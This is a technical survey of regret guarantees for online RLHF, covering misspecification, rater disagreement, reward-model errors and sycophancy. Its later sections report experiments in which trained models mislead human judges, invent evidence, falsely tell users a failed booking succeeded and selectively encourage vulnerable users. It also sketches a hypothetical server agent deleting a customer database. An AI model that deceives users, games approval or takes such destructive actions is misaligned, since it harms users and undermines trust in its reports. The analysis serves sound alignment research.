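KL-regularized regret is the amount by which the learner's value on the objective falls below this ideal policy's, summed over rounds. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that when the learner's policy has the same form but uses an estimated reward, the shortfall in each round equals the KL divergence of the learner's policy from the ideal policy, divided by η. The regret is zero only if the learner gives every response the same probability as the ideal policy does.

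The KL penalty greatly reduces the regret from small errors. Suppose response A is 0.05 better than B, but the learner estimates that B is 0.05 better than A. Suppose also that the reference policy gives each response half the time and η is 1. Without the penalty, the learner always shows B and loses 0.05 per round. With the penalty, it shows A 48.75% of the time instead of the ideal 51.25%, and its regret is 0.00125 per round. If both the true gap and the error are 10 times smaller, the loss falls by a factor of 10 without the penalty and 100 with it. In general, the penalty makes the loss proportional to the square of the error. Errors shrink roughly as 1/√t after t rounds, so the loss in round t is about 1/√t without the penalty and about 1/t with it. Over a million rounds, these losses add up to about 2,000 and 14, respectively.

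Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, used this observation to prove the first logarithmic bound for the online problem. Earlier proofs had discarded the penalty partway through and ended with √T. The learner in the 2025 paper observes rewards directly, though Zhao, Ye and colleagues expect the result to carry over to comparisons. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of any response it is uncertain about. Its regret is on the order of η × D × log(NT), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D is the eluder dimension, which measures how many times a learner can encounter responses whose rewards the earlier data did not predict. For linear rewards, D is roughly the number of features. If every response can have a reward unrelated to all the others, D is as large as the number of responses.

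### What zero regret leaves in place

A logarithmic bound brings the learner close to the ideal policy quickly, so the conduct it secures depends on how the ideal policy behaves. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain harmful response with probability 0.001. Suppose also that all other responses have the same reward, and that the harmful one falls short of it by a scaled gap of 3, meaning that η times the difference is 3. The ideal policy then gives the harmful response with probability

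0.001 × e^(−3) / (0.999 + 0.001 × e^(−3)) ≈ 0.00005,

or about 50 times per million responses. A learner that does the same has zero regret.

A learner that gives the harmful response less often than the ideal policy has positive regret. Suppose η is 1 and the learner never gives the harmful response but gives the others in the same proportions as the ideal policy. Its regret over a million rounds is about 50. If it instead gives the harmful response twice as often as the ideal policy, its regret is only about 19. Eliminating the response adds more regret than doubling its frequency because the objective values closeness to the reference policy in itself, and the reference policy sometimes gives that response.

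The gap depends on how consistently people reject the response. With η equal to 1, a gap of 3 means they prefer an ordinary response 95% of the time. If they preferred the ordinary response 99.9% of the time, the gap would be 6.9 and the ideal policy would give the harmful response about once per million. The damage a response does affects the gap only through these choices, so a subtle error in a drug dose could have a smaller gap than an insult.

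Developers can make the harmful response rarer by weakening the penalty. With η equal to 2, the scaled gap in the first case rises to 6 and the rate of harmful responses falls from 50 to 2.5 per million. The rate never reaches zero, because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probability by a positive number. A reference policy that gives the harmful response less often lowers the rate in proportion.

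### Exploration through ordinary sampling

Zhao and colleagues' bonus is hard to compute for a language model, but *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows that a learner can do without it. The learner fits a reward function to the comparisons so far, puts it into the formula for the ideal policy, and samples responses from the resulting policy. The method is "greedy" because the learner relies on its current estimate, though the responses are still random. The paper proves logarithmic regret for comparisons, both under the Bradley–Terry model and for general preferences.

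Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, simplify the argument and remove the eluder dimension from the bound. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any two policies the algorithm could produce then give a response probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). The learner therefore cannot stop trying a response that the ideal policy would give, and data collected under earlier policies remain informative about the current one. After t rounds, the squared error of the fitted reward on earlier data is at most on the order of log(NT/δ)/t. On the responses that matter now, it is at most e^(2η) times that. Adding up over the rounds gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, a regret on the order of

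η × e^(2η) × log T × log(NT/δ).

The factor e^(2η) limits what this bound can guarantee. With a million rounds, a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 3,300 for η = 1 and 540,000 for η = 3, leaving out constants. For η = 5 it is 49 million, more than 20 times the largest regret possible in such a run.

The bound is strongest when the penalty keeps the model close to the reference policy, including that policy's rare faults. This conflicts with the aim of suppressing harmful responses. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the scaled gap is at most η. To reduce a response's probability from one in a thousand under the reference policy to one in a million, η has to be at least 6.9, and η × e^(2η) is then about 6.9 million.

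Adding a bonus for uncertain responses avoids the exponential factor but makes the regret bound depend on the eluder dimension again. Wang and colleagues prove that regret with a bonus grows as the smaller of ηD and √(DT), ignoring logarithms. They also compared greedy sampling with the bonus method in a simulation with three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and direct rewards. Each method ran for 5,000 rounds with 10 random seeds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret when η was small or moderate. As η rose towards 2,000, greedy sampling sometimes kept choosing inferior responses, and the bonus method did better.

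The regret in the comparison-based theorems also leaves out half of the responses people see. In the algorithm as Wang and colleagues describe it, the learned policy generates the first response in each pair and the reference policy generates the second, but only the learned policy counts towards regret. If the reference policy's value on the objective is 0.2 below the ideal policy's, counting a million of its responses would add 200,000 to the regret. Leaving them out is harmless if paid raters read the pairs and users later see only the learned policy's responses. But an assistant that learns from its users' choices shows a user the reference policy's response in every round.

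### Cyclic preferences

If preferences can form cycles, no reward function describes them, and the comparator has to change again. Wang and colleagues use a game in which two policies compete for people's preference and each pays a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The new comparator is the game's Nash equilibrium policy, a von Neumann winner adjusted for the penalty. At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its policy. Regret in each round is the equilibrium value minus what the learned policy would achieve against its strongest opponent.

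For this problem, the regret of greedy sampling is on the order of η × e^(3η) × log T × log(NT/δ), where N now counts candidate preference functions. According to Wang and colleagues, the full bound in the earlier proof contained e^(9η). At η = 2, e^(3η) is about 400 and e^(9η) is about 66 million. Both bounds still require realizability, but the class now has to contain the true preference function instead of a true reward.

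Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential dependence on η by assuming more about the data. In their model, the features of two responses and an unknown matrix determine which one people tend to prefer, and the matrix can represent cyclic preferences. They prove that the loss is proportional to the squared error for a broad family of penalties, including KL divergence. Greedy sampling then has regret on the order of ηd⁴(log T)²/C, where C measures how well an exploration policy covers all the features. It also satisfies a bound that does not depend on η, d²√(T/C) up to logarithmic factors.

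These bounds are also loose at realistic scales. C is at most 1/d, so with 10 features, a million rounds and η equal to 1, both bounds exceed a million even with the best possible coverage. Regret again excludes the second response in each pair, which comes from the exploration policy. Lee and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that only the learned policy is deployed. Their assumption that an exploration policy covers every feature is also hard to meet for rare kinds of harm. For example, a learner can estimate how people judge instructions for making a poison only if the exploration policy writes responses with the relevant features.

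### Bounded regret for the top-ranked response

Kang studies how long a learner takes to identify the best response, rather than to match all the ideal policy's probabilities, and measures this with "temperature-zero" regret. Temperature controls how random a language model's responses are, and at zero there is no randomness. The regret in each round is the gap between the highest true reward available and the true reward of the response that the fitted reward function ranks highest. Under greedy online RLHF, the expected total regret stays below a constant, written O(1), however long the run lasts.

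The theorem requires three conditions:

- Realizability: the true reward function belongs to the class the learner searches.
- Compactness: for any tolerance, a finite list of reward functions comes within that tolerance of every function in the class. The class must also contain its own limits, and rewards must vary continuously with the response.
- Margin: under every reward function in the class, and for almost every prompt, one response beats all others by at least a fixed amount.

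The proof first shows that the reward class yields only finitely many rules for choosing the top response. This follows from compactness, because two reward functions that differ by less than half the margin everywhere rank the same response first. Every wrong rule loses at least a fixed amount of reward, and every reward function behind a wrong rule predicts people's choices worse than the true one by at least a fixed amount. Greedy sampling keeps generating comparisons that reveal this difference, because it never moves a response's probability too far from the reference policy's. The chance that the learner still follows a wrong rule therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the expected losses add up to a finite total.

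A constant can still be very large. In Kang's formula, the rate of exponential decline depends on how much worse the wrong functions predict. If they raise the average prediction loss by 0.1, which is a large gap given that random guessing has a loss of 0.69, and if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and η is 1, the formula only guarantees that the chance of a wrong rule falls by a factor of e about every 280 million rounds. The bound then guarantees nothing useful for a run of a million rounds.

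The margin condition is restrictive, since two equally good wordings of the same answer are enough to violate it. Kang argues that it should be read as a separation between candidate responses that people can tell apart. Even then, it has to hold for every reward function in the class. Suppose one function ranks A first, another ranks B first, and the first can be changed gradually into the second without leaving the class. At some point the top response has to change, and there the margin is zero or close to it. The theorem therefore has content only for classes made up of separate pieces. If any function can be changed gradually into any other, as when the weights may take any values within a range, the condition can hold only if all the functions already have the same best response to almost every prompt, which leaves the learner almost nothing to learn about which response is best.

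Kang's simulation avoids the problem by using a favorable case. It has six possible responses, prompts described by five numbers, and a reference policy that gives each response equally often. The program searched random problems until the 47th, in which the best response led by at least 0.27 for all 20,000 prompts, above the required 0.2. Over 50 runs of 200 rounds for each of three values of η, the loss from the top-ranked response fell almost to zero well before round 100. As Kang acknowledges, the simulation's class of reward functions does not satisfy the margin condition because it includes one that ties all six responses. The simulation shows that learning can be fast when the true reward has a clear winner, a weaker condition than the theorem's.

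Above all, temperature-zero regret does not count the responses people receive during learning, which the algorithm samples from its current policy at ordinary temperature. In the earlier example, the learner could rank a harmless response first from the start, and so have zero temperature-zero regret, while still sampling the harmful one 50 times per million responses. The measure would describe users' experience only if the deployed system always gave the response with the highest fitted reward. Finding that response among 10^500 is not feasible, so a real system would choose the best of a small random sample.

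### Exact computation and small experiments

The theorems count comparisons and mostly leave out the computing needed to use them. They assume that the learner can do the following:

- Exact fitting: find the reward or preference function that best explains all the comparisons so far. Training a neural network finds a good fit but does not guarantee the best one.
- Exact policy updates: give every response the probability in the formula for the ideal policy. Making the probabilities add up to 1 requires a sum over all possible responses. Developers instead adjust the model in many small steps, using a sample of its responses.
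- Exact equilibria: for cyclic preferences, solve the game between the two policies after each fit. Lee and colleagues assume a subroutine that does this and do not claim that it is efficient.
- Search over pairs: for the algorithms that choose the most informative pair, examine every pair of candidates. With 1,000 candidates there are about 500,000 pairs. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) reduces this to 999 by first picking the response with the highest estimated reward and then choosing an opponent for it.

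Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and Kang proves that his bound also applies to an online version of it. But the proof assumes that DPO is optimized exactly, and Kang notes that approximate versions of DPO and of training with a separate reward model need not produce the same policies. A model that stops short of the optimum has an additional error that these regret bounds do not include.

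The experiments accompanying the theorems are small enough for exact or nearly exact computation. Kang took his setup from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, where greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with more elaborate policies. When there are only a handful of possible responses, the reference policy tries each one often, so ordinary sampling explores well. These tests do not measure how long it takes to find a response that the reference policy gives once in a million prompts.

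Zhao and colleagues cite large language models as evidence that the KL penalty speeds up learning. Their examples are a 52-billion-parameter version of Claude and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, far fewer than earlier systems such as AlphaGo needed. The comparison fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because both language models had already learned a great deal from text before this training began. A test of the penalty would train the same model on the same task with and without it.

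## When the true preferences lie outside the model

Even if a learner could do all these computations exactly, its guarantee would still depend on realizability, the assumption that its class of functions contains the true one. Any manageable class simplifies what people want, so this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly for a language model's users. How much of the guarantee remains depends on where the proofs use the assumption and how far the true function is from the class.

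### Where the proofs use realizability

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, state the assumption in its usual form. The learner has a class of functions that give every response to every prompt a reward between −B and B, and the true reward function is in that class. In each round, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the function r₁ in the class that best fits the past choices, and select the response a that r₁ ranks highest.
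2. Form a confidence set of all the functions in the class that fit the past choices almost as well as r₁.
3. Find the function r₂ in this set and the response b that together maximize 2r₂(b) − r₁(b) − 2r₂(a). Show a and b.

Step 3 looks for a response that could plausibly be much better than a. The chosen r₂ and b score at least as high as any other function in the set combined with any other response. If the true function is in the set, this includes the true function combined with the best response, and a few lines of algebra give

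regret ≤ (error in r₁'s gap) + 2 × (error in r₂'s gap).

Here regret is the sum of the two responses' shortfalls, and a function's gap is its estimate of the difference in reward between a and b. The learner observes a comparison between these two responses, so the errors shrink as data accumulate.

A wrong function can fit the past choices better than the true one only by chance, and the confidence set is wide enough to allow for this. The true function therefore stays in the set with high probability, provided it is in the class. Otherwise it is never in the set, and the inequality can fail. The set still shrinks around the wrong functions that fit best, so the learner's estimated uncertainty falls and it stops testing alternatives.

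The proof in *Efficient and optimal algorithms for contextual dueling bandits under realizability* uses the assumption differently. Its learner relies on a regression method that predicts duels almost as accurately as the best function in the class. These predictions must be close to the true preferences if the class contains them, but otherwise they only have to be about as good as those of the best wrong function.

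Suppose a learner describes each answer by one feature, whether it cites a source. Half of the prompts are medical questions, where a source adds 1 to the reward, and half are requests for condolence letters, where a source subtracts 0.5. People choose the version with a source 73% of the time for medical questions and 38% of the time for letters, or 55% overall. The best single weight is therefore about 0.22. Because the weight is positive, the learner puts a source in every condolence letter and loses 0.5 in half of the rounds, or 250,000 over a million rounds. More comparisons make the estimate of the weight more precise but do not reduce this loss.

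### A model that is off by ε

When the class comes close to the truth everywhere, a weaker bound holds. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study a learner that observes rewards directly and assumes they are a weighted sum of d features. The true rewards differ from the best such sum by at most ε for every action. With unlimited actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bound is

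d√T + ε√d·T.

The first term is the usual regret from learning. The second grows linearly with the number of rounds, so average regret need not tend to zero. The table uses ε = 0.01, d = 100 and rewards with a range of 1.

| Rounds T | d√T | ε√d·T | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 10 million | 0.11 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 1 billion | 0.101 |

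A learner whose model is wrong by at most 1% of the range can thus lose 10% of the range in every round. The full bound also multiplies the linear term by log T, though Lattimore and colleagues show that a learner that knows ε can avoid this factor. They also prove that when there are about as many actions as rounds, no algorithm can in general improve on the bound by more than logarithmic factors.

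The factor √d comes from extrapolation. With 100 features and no noise, the method tests about 630 well-chosen actions and predicts the rest. Each test can be off by 0.01, and a prediction for an untested action combines many tests, so its error can reach about 0.15. The best action may be underrated by that much and another overrated by as much, so the action with the highest prediction may fall short of the best one by 0.30. Guaranteeing a shortfall barely above 0.01 would, for some sets of features, require trying more than 100,000 actions.

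Lattimore and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction does not have this problem. If a model only has to be accurate on average, over cases like its training data, its error stays close to ε. A bandit instead picks the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is often too high.

Other kinds of error do less damage. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows the model's error on an action to grow in proportion to how far that action falls short of the best one, so the model has to be accurate only for actions close to the best. Sublinear regret is then possible again. But to use either result, a developer has to know something about the model's errors on responses that nobody has tested.

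### Competing with the best policy in a class

An agnostic bound does not assume realizability. It instead compares the learner with the best policy in a given class, whatever the true preferences are. Dudík and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for contextual dueling bandits. For learners that observe rewards, *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) proves that agnostic regret can grow more slowly than √T under conditions similar to a margin between the best policy and the rest.

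In the example with sources, the class might contain only two policies, one that always cites a source and one that never does. Always citing earns 0.25 more reward on average, so a learner that always cites, even in condolence letters, has zero agnostic regret. Citing sources only for medical questions would earn another 0.25 per round, but that policy is not in the class. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) points out that small regret means high reward when realizability holds, because the comparator is then the best policy possible. Without realizability, the best policy in the class may be a poor one.

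Enlarging the policy class adds little to Dudík and colleagues' regret bound but makes the computation harder. Fast agnostic methods for ordinary bandits estimate the regret of every policy in the class as they learn. According to *Efficient and optimal algorithms for contextual dueling bandits under realizability*, a dueling learner would have to incur large regret to obtain such estimates. The paper leaves open whether some other fast method could achieve √T regret.

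### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model generally fails for a group whose members disagree, even when it holds for each member. Suppose half of the raters give answers A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half have no preference. Under the model, the first half prefer A to B and B to C 88% of the time each, and A to C 98% of the time, while the others choose at random. The whole group therefore prefers A to B and B to C 69% of the time each, and A to C 74% of the time. A reward function that matched the first two figures would predict 83% for the third, so none fits all three, however many comparisons the learner collects.

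Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of hidden context, meaning information that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive, such as who the rater is, what instructions the rater followed, or the day of the week. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks responses by their Borda scores, which can differ from their average value to users. In their example, an assistant helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students greatly.

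The conflict can arise with only two answers. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. Each user always picks the answer they value more. A wins 60% of duels, so it is the winner under every definition in the literature, and a learner that always shows A has zero preference regret. But the average value is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so over a million rounds the learner produces 300,000 fewer units of value than if it had always shown B. Always showing B would have given it a preference regret of 100,000.

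No amount of this data would reveal the problem, because a group with different values can produce the same win rate. Suppose everyone in another group values A at 0.9, while 60% value B at 0 and 40% value it at 1.0. A again wins 60% of duels, but its average value is now 0.9 and B's is only 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot identify which responses have the higher average value. They also show that the fitted ranking does match average value if individual users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The first group violates this condition because its users disagree about A but agree about B.

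The regret bound does not establish that average value is the right goal, which is debatable. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that average value gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which would help the poorer students but could be dangerous in other cases.

Hidden context also arises when developers combine data from different instructions. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness gave the harmful answer a higher reward for 3.7% of these prompts, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. The model trained on both kinds of data gave the harmful answer a higher reward for 25.1%.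 The researchers then trained a model that estimates a distribution of rewards for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that distribution reduced the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### How much value the comparisons can lose

In the example with 60% and 40%, users always pick the answer they value more. If they sometimes pick the other one, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, how often they do so shows how strongly they feel. In this model, a user who values A more than B by v picks A with probability σ(βv), where a larger β means more consistent choices. With β = 10, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, because they value the two answers almost equally, and the minority almost always picks B. A then wins 44% of duels, and the learner correctly shows B. A wins most duels only when β exceeds about 16.

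Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst loss that can occur in this model. They let each user value every answer between 0 and 1, and define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. If every user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

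even with infinitely many users. This is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof constructs a group of users whose comparisons contain no information. With β = 5, suppose about 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority's strong preferences then cancel the majority's weak ones, so each answer wins half of its duels. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average value of the others, but a learner can only guess which answer is special.

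Nash learning, which looks for a von Neumann winner among policies close to the reference policy, achieves exactly this lowest possible distortion. A policy with zero regret against that winner therefore provides at least 39% of the best achievable average value when β is 5, and 20% when β is 10. This turns a guarantee about winning duels into a weak guarantee about value to users. If the best policy gave every user a value of 0.9, a policy that gave 60% of them a worthless answer could still meet the 39% guarantee.

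Standard RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most of order β² without a limit on KL divergence, but can grow exponentially in β with one. In Gölz and colleagues' example, the policy must choose between answers a and b, but raters have mostly compared each of them with a third answer, c, which the reference policy almost never gives. The reward model ranks b above a because b does slightly better against c, although a is worth far more to the average user. If developers do not choose the two answers in a pair independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β.

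The exponential loss depends on a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when both sets of answers come from the same distribution. That case is closer to online RLHF, at least at the start of training.

### A reward model that is accurate on its training data

Even if all raters agree and the model class contains the true preferences, a reward model can be wrong about responses that are rare in its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a small average error on the training distribution guarantees low regret for a policy that maximizes the learned reward. They call a distribution safe, for a given error and regret, if every reward model with at most that error leads to a policy with less than that regret.

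The positive theorem is that any distribution that gives every response some probability is safe if the error is small enough. But the error has to shrink with the probability of the rarest response, and for a language model that probability is far too small for this to be practical. The negative theorem fixes the error first. A distribution is then unsafe if some high-regret policy produces only responses that are rare in the distribution. Fluri and colleagues prove versions of both theorems for policies penalized for departing from the reference policy.

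Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain many harmful answers in plain English but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If the reward model mistakenly scores that style highly, its average error hardly changes.

In KL-regularized training, a small increase in the reward model's average error can greatly change the ideal policy. Suppose the cat-emoji style accounts for one in 100,000 responses, both in the training data and under the reference policy, and that η is 1. The style should score 3 points below all other responses, but the reward model scores it 11.5 points above them. This adds only 0.00015 to the average error, yet by the formula for the ideal policy, the trained policy uses the style in about half of its responses.

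Adding examples of this style would fix this error. But if there are 10,000 harmful styles with nothing in common, at least one makes up no more than one in 10,000 training examples, whatever mix the developers choose. Fluri and colleagues prove that no training distribution is safe when there are enough bad policies that act in completely different ways.

These theorems concern the worst case. A distribution counts as unsafe if a single bad reward model fits it, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri's summary acknowledges that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and does not settle how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

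A fixed dataset also supports only limited optimization in a more typical case. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that training can raise the average true reward by at most σ√(2m), where m is the smaller of the KL divergence from the reference policy and log(1 + 2n), and n is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. The gain is therefore at most 3.6 standard deviations with 300 relevant comparisons and 4.2 with 3,000. Once the KL divergence exceeds log(1 + 2n), moving further from the reference policy brings no guaranteed benefit. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a large reward model in place of human raters, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

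### Whether online data closes the gap

Aouad and colleagues assume that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which responses to compare. Online RLHF uses this information, because the current policy writes the responses. Once half of the chatbot's answers contain cat emojis, raters will see and reject them. The average error on the new data is then about 7 points instead of 0.00015, and the next fit will correct it. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem that supports this reply. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset, such as DPO, need data that cover the responses of every policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only those of the best policy.

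This is a good answer to rare responses if raters recognize the harm and it is acceptable for people to see those responses during training. The second condition is easier to meet with paid raters than with an assistant that learns from its users, because that assistant gives someone the bomb instructions before it learns not to. Regret bounds that use the eluder dimension allow for such surprises but limit their number. If each of the 10,000 styles needs its own correction, the limit is at least 10,000. The last update before release also needs a separate check, since it can move the policy toward responses that nobody has compared.

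Online data does not solve the other two problems. The learner in Lattimore and colleagues' paper chooses its own data in every round, but its bound still contains the term ε√d·T. If no function in the class is right everywhere, correcting an error on one kind of response can create an error on another, as with the medical answers and the condolence letters. New comparisons from the same divided group of users also produce the same 60% and 40%, so the learner still cannot tell which answer has the higher average value.

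### Too weak to model its users, strong enough to harm them

Realizability is more plausible for larger models, because they can represent more of what people want. So a regret bound that assumes realizability may guarantee nothing for less capable systems, which can still do harm. The damage a system can do depends on the actions available to it, and it may be able to run code or move money long before it can represent its users' preferences accurately.

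Suppose an assistant manages a company's servers and has learned, correctly, that its users like fast systems with plenty of free space. It can serve that preference by deleting large files. If its class of reward functions cannot represent the difference between a temporary file and the only copy of a customer database, no comparison will teach it that difference. The bound for a model that is off by ε does not help, because ε is the largest error over all actions and so is at least as large as the error on deleting the database. The agnostic bound helps only if the class contains a policy that leaves the database alone and one deletion affects the average enough for the learner to prefer that policy.

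One proposed remedy is a second guarantee that holds whether or not the learner can model its users. It would require the system to do no serious harm compared with a baseline policy that is already fairly safe, such as leaving all files in place until someone approves a deletion. A system that could not predict its users' answers would fall back on the baseline and be less useful. This guarantee also needs assumptions, including that the baseline really is safe and that people's views do not change too fast. However, developers can examine a baseline directly, and they have no direct way to check that a class of functions contains everything their users care about.

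## When raters prefer what does not serve them

Suppose all the assumptions so far hold: the learner's class contains the true preferences, users agree with one another, their tastes stay fixed, and the learner computes everything exactly. A regret bound then guarantees that the learner soon shows people mostly the responses they would choose. Those responses may still be bad for them, because regret measures only what people choose. If people choose flattery over accuracy, an assistant that always flatters them has zero regret.

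### Preference regret and rater error

A response's preference gap is how far its reward, as inferred from people's choices, falls below the reward of their favorite response. Its true gap is how far its benefit to them falls below that of the response that would serve them best. If rater error is the true gap minus the preference gap, then over any run

true loss = preference regret + total rater error.

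The equation is true by definition if benefit and reward share a scale. It is useful because a regret bound limits only the preference regret.

For example, someone asks an assistant whether to invest their savings in a friend's restaurant. A flattering answer praises the plan, and an accurate one points out that the rent is too high. If people choose the flattering answer 62% of the time, its reward under the Bradley–Terry model is about 0.5 higher. Suppose the flattering answer is also 0.4 worse for them.

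| Answer | Preference gap | True gap | Rater error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Over a million rounds, a learner that always gives the accurate answer has a true loss of zero and a preference regret of 500,000. A bound of 1,000 on preference regret guarantees a true loss of at least 399,200, because the learner can give the accurate answer at most 2,000 times and must flatter people in at least 998,000 rounds.

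If rater error averages c per round, the true loss is R(T) + cT, where R(T) is the preference regret. When R(T) is sublinear, the average true loss per round approaches c. With c = 0.4 and a million rounds, improving the regret from √T to log T lowers the true loss only from 401,000 to about 400,014.

Rater error can arise with a single rater, unlike the problem of pooling raters with different tastes. The rater may see that an answer is flattering and like it anyway, or may not notice what is wrong with it.

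### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, on April 25, 2025, and began to reverse it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

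Before the release, a small group of users had tried the model and liked it, and it had done well on the company's standard evaluations. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company went with the users' reactions. A trial that counts thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side choices can detect a fall in preference regret but not rater error, so a model that has become better at flattery looks like an improvement.

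### Training on approval

Two experiments tested what happens when training rewards approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. Both had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers paid people to judge the outputs, with a bonus for correct judgments. Judges had up to 3 minutes per answer or 10 minutes per program.

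For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators relied on similar checks.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
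| Questions: general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was rater error. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less. This suggests that the approval-based reward caused the problem.

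Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users gave low ratings when they heard about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use, and only 2% rewarded the assistant for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognize these users from the information it had about them, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit such ratings, but it doesn't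 show how many real people would give them.

In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either tended to affirm what they had done or did not. Those who talked with the affirming model rated its responses 9% higher, rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Some may have been in the right, since nobody else judged these conflicts. But the effects on judgment were larger in another experiment, in which 804 people read about disputes where an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong.

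Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who have these conversations may rate more generously in general, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

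### From raters' tastes to a model's behavior

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a model learns raters' preference for agreement. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, the fitted reward favors agreement with a user's false belief when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one is positive. This average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences.

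KL-regularized training can amplify the bias. Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing response has a reward 1 higher than every correcting one. The ideal policy then agrees 40% of the time when η is 1 and 65% when η is 2, and a learner with zero KL-regularized regret matches these rates exactly.

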